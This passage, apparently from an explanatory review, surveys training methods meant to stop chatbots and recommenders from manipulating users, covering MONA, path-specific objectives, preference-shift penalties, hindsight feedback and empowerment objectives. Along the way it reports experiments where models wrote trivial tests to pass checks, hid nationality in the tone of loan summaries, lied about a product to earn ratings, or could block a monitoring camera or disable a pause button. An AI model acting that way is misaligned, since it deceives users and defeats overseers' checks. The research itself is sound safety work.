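| People who have used the newer chatbot for weeks | No higher | Higher | Higher |

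Several explanations may be true at once, so testing the last row requires a control group. The researcher would randomly assign people to use the old or the new chatbot for several weeks, then give both groups the same answers to rate. A difference between the groups would show that the new chatbot had changed how people judge, even if both groups had the same fixed flaw in their judgment from the start.

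Wen and colleagues' study covers the first three rows. Live tests like those at Meta and OpenAI come closer to the last, but users in those tests rate their own conversations, so both their requests and their standards may differ. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how a difference in requests can make the better model look worse. In its example, two models each produce a usable first email 90% of the time, but one writes more excellent ones, and its users go on to attempt harder emails. In the second round, that model succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the other, even though the first is at least as good at both easy and hard emails. A model could likewise raise its success rate by steering people towards easy requests.

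Testing both models on the same prompts removes the effect of users' adaptation, and comparing the result with a live test shows how large that effect was. The comparison doesn't show whether users changed their requests or their standards, so the researcher also needs people with different experience to rate identical answers.

A further experiment could test whether training exploits shifts that a chatbot causes in its raters' judgement. The researcher would train two copies of a chatbot, one on ratings from new people in every round and the other on ratings from people who keep using it. Both copies could exploit fixed flaws and errors in the reward model, but only the second could benefit from changing how its raters judge. The experiment could use a harmless habit, such as a particular tone, so that nobody has to spend weeks with a manipulative chatbot.

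The comparison would need many participants. In a simple model of conversations, Li multiplies how strongly users react to the chatbot by how strongly it reacts to them. If the product is below 1, longer conversations make the comparison more precise. If it is above 1, small early chance differences grow at every turn, and the noise increases exponentially with conversation length.

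## Training methods that limit the machine's influence

A developer who finds that a chatbot earns more reward by changing its users can redesign the training to remove this incentive. Researchers have proposed changes to the objective, the planning horizon, the feedback, the raters and the goal itself.

### Cutting the path through the person

A recommender can earn more clicks by picking better articles, or by making its users' tastes easier to predict. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to reward it for the better articles alone. In simplified form, their causal diagram has two paths from the machine's action to its reward:

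action → articles shown → clicks

action → user's preferences → clicks

In a causal diagram, a machine can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to its reward. The method deletes the arrow from the action to the person's preferences, along with any indirect route between them, so that influencing those preferences no longer increases the machine's reward.

Real users still react to what they see, and only the scoring changes. Training scores each action a as if the user's preferences had developed as they would under some default action ā:

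score(a) = V(a, Z(ā)),

where Z(ā) stands for the preferences that would follow from the default. The designer can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a trusted policy, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze preferences at their present values.

In the help example, Z is the patient's effort. If the default is no help, training scores every level of help against an effort of 2, and the best level is 1, as in the first round of retraining. This earns slightly less than the truly optimal level of 0.8. For the company that profits from dependent patients, the same cut lowers the best level of help from 1.6 to 1. Cutting the path deletes the response term, which removes both the exploitation and the useful influence. If the designer instead freezes effort at its latest recorded value and keeps updating the record, the method becomes repeated retraining and ends at a help level of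 4/3.

An agent with no incentive to influence someone may still do so. In one simulation, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long path. But if it sometimes moves at random, it may knock the person in by accident and then take the short path, which is now clear.

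Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Cutting the path caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations moved preferences, and accurate ones moved them faster because they showed the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a condition they call stability. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but proving that something is stable remains an open problem.

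The designer also needs a causal model of the person, because experiments alone generally can't measure the score over several steps. The score combines the articles that follow from one action with the preferences that follow from another. Someone must also decide which parts of a person to protect.

*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a similar counterfactual to language models. Its method locates the internal signals that carry a model's answer, confidence and caveats, and moves them towards the values they take when the model has no incentive to misreport. In three families of models, this made answers more resistant to pressure from the user but still responsive to evidence, and the benefit carried over to a sycophancy benchmark. However, the method doesn't address the model's influence on the user.

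### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

A machine with a short horizon has less incentive to manipulate people slowly, but, like the recommender that offered clickbait, it also lacks foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", has an overseer supply the foresight.

MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces the expected later rewards with an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this score on what happens afterwards.

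Suppose a chatbot earns a better rating for its second reply if its first reply has lowered the user's expectations. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first reply some credit for that rating. Under MONA, the chatbot gains nothing by lowering expectations unless doing so raises the first reply's own reward or the overseer approves of it. The chatbot can still learn useful kinds of influence if the overseer understands them. For example, a therapist who knows that patients slack off could approve of giving them less help.

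The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

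In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality.

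Neither task involved people whom the model could influence. In a third test, an agent on a grid could block the camera that monitored it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this test and extends it to learned approval.

MONA can't prevent faults that take only a single step, such as flattery that raters reward at once. The machine is still rewarded for making its current action look wise to the overseer. It may also never learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems far more capable than those of early 2025, for which they didn't recommend it.

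### Penalising shifts in preferences

Since even a short-sighted recommender can change people's tastes, a designer may prefer to measure the change directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts with records of which items users saw and chose. A neural network learns to predict each user's next preferences, and a version of the Boltzmann rule turns those preferences into predicted choices that the designer can check against the records. The network can then simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

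The designer also picks some paths of development to trust. The researchers use two: preferences stay where they started, or they develop as they would under random recommendations. The new objective scores the same items three times, by the user's preferences at the time and by each of the trusted alternatives. This table gives the average totals for simulated users:

| Preferences used for scoring | Recommender trained for engagement only | Recommender trained with the penalty |
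|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Engagement fell by about 30%, a substantial loss for a company. The large gains in the other two rows are less surprising, because the penalised recommender was trained on those scores.

Both recommenders in the table were trained with the simulated users themselves, whereas a real designer would have to use the learned model. When the researchers trained with the learned model, adding the penalty lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one, which most needed checking. It put that recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true score.

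The experiment can't show how real preferences change. The researchers built their simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded, and assumed that the designer knew how preferences lead to choices. Predictions remained fairly accurate when this assumption was somewhat wrong. With real users, the records would also have to cover a variety of recommenders. The penalty can also discourage welcome changes, such as a new love of jazz.

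### Feedback after the consequences

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by raising false hopes. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to simulate what the person does with the advice and what happens as a result, then show the rater this simulated outcome before the rating is given.

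Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot claims that one of the shop's televisions has it, the customer buys that television and leaves satisfied. Simulating the outcome of the purchase exposes the missing feature, so the lie no longer earns a good rating. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by lying, because the simulator works out what the television can do without relying on the chatbot's claims.

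The researchers trained two copies of the small model Llama-3-8B on a simulated customer's ratings, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. They then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the two assistants for an imaginary shopping task with a fixed requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
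| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item. The assistants received nearly equal immediate ratings, although one led people to much worse decisions. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct false expectations, at least when a single fact determines whether the advice was good. On a separate test of sycophancy, hindsight training improved the original model's score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

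Because the participants had fixed requirements, the study couldn't test what happens when a chatbot changes what people want. Hindsight offers little protection against such changes, as the case of the converted Bob shows. The simulation must also run long enough to include any harm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

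The MONA paper objects that hindsight rewards the machine for outcomes it helped to bring about. In a variant of its loan task, approval depended on a second, frozen model's decision based on the summary. The model in training again encoded nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model used this signal without recognising it. A shopping assistant might similarly learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. The paper favours withholding outcomes from the overseer and finding other ways to catch faults within a single step. For a chatbot that gives one piece of advice, hindsight seems better, because the main danger is a lie that the rater can't yet detect. The objection is stronger for an agent that acts over many steps and can shape the outcomes that determine its rating.

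### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the human model, whereas designers usually try to make the model fit people. Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a grid game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

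An algorithm can interpret such comparisons in several ways. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Under the regret model, they prefer the route whose decisions come closer to the best possible play. The two models can therefore rank routes differently, for example when a vehicle picks up a coin, which earns points, but neglects the goal, which is a poor decision.

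The researchers tried three ways to make people follow one model or the other:

- Showing each route's points or regret moved choices towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01 for both, with about 40 people per group). This requires knowing the true reward, which real designers don't.
- Teaching people to calculate points or regret also worked for both models (p < 0.01, with 10 people per group). When people then judged a different game, only the lesson on points had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring.
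- Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the partial-return model (p < 0.05, with nine people per group). A question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

Teaching people to follow a model more closely didn't always produce better learned rewards. After the lesson on points, people's choices fit the partial-return model better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving than rewards learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns. Developers should therefore check the learned rewards as well as how closely people follow the model.

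Teaching people how to choose could help measure their values, or it could manipulate those values. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules and tried to change only how people turned those rules into choices, much as a careful survey explains its rating scale. They could check their results because they had set the scoring rules themselves. In ordinary RLHF, nobody knows θ, so nobody could check whether a lesson intended to explain the scale had also changed what raters value. Teaching raters that confident answers are better would tell them what to prefer, while asking them to consider an answer's long-term effects would only clarify the question.

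A developer could test whether training changes only how raters use the scale by training a random half of them and then letting everyone choose between outcomes they will actually receive. If it does, both halves should choose alike. Small changes in wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one model significantly moved people towards another. If the machine chose the lesson and was rewarded for predicting its raters, it would have an incentive to pick whatever made them most predictable.

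### Increasing people's options instead of inferring their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid inferring what any individual wants. Their robot tries to increase people's power, defined as the ability to reach many possible goals. With the settings used in their experiment, a person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

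where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever they pursue has 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. When several people are involved, the formula is designed so that giving others more power can't make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options.

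In a small grid world, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs, without being told that the person wanted to get through the door.

The robot still needs a human model, because V(g) depends on how the person would act while pursuing each goal. The model includes the person's habits, mistakes and expectations about other people. Suppose the robot can offer any number of options, each leading to a different goal, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The best number of options is about e^β − 1, or six if β = 2 and two if β = 1. A robot that overestimates β, which measures how consistently the person chooses, will therefore offer too many options.

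The objective can also reward manipulation. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helps people reach their goals. It might also disable its pause button if its model predicts that pausing would greatly reduce people's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people expect of each other and what they do.

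Later work still needs a model of the human. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar objective and assumes a model of how people pursue each goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows in simulation that an assistant trained to empower one user can disempower a bystander. The people in the paper's simulations don't adapt to the assistant.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a related idea to a coding assistant. They reason that people have little influence over the result while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop when a real decision comes up. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of a human-written program is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. If every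 token (a short piece of text) had a 90% probability and the threshold was 50%, the suggestion would be six tokens long.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study shows that such an assistant can be useful, but it didn't measure whether people's own decisions changed. The model of the programmer is the language model that scores the code, and it does not learn from how programmers react to the assistant.

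### Comparing the methods

These methods address different faults, so a developer may need more than one. Hindsight feedback can stop a chatbot from exploiting raters' false expectations, while a shift penalty is meant to stop it from changing their tastes. None of the language-model experiments tested whether a method prevents a model from changing people's standards over time. The evidence on that question comes from simulated users.

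| Method | Human model it needs | Useful influence it gives up | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | How the person would develop under a default policy | Any benefit that comes through the protected part of the person | Two simulations |
| MONA | An overseer's forecast of where each action leads | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand | Two language-model tasks and a grid world, without human users |
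| Shift penalty | How preferences lead to choices and how recommendations change them | Welcome changes outside the trusted range | Simulated users |
| Hindsight feedback | What people do with advice and what follows | Benefits that appear after the simulation ends | 200 people with imaginary purchases |
| Training raters | The preference model that raters learn to follow | None directly, because it changes the raters and not the machine's objective | Groups of 9 to 43 people in grid games |
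| Maximising power | How people would pursue each possible goal | Help with a person's actual goal when it reduces their other options | Five runs in a grid world, and a related coding assistant tested by 18 people |
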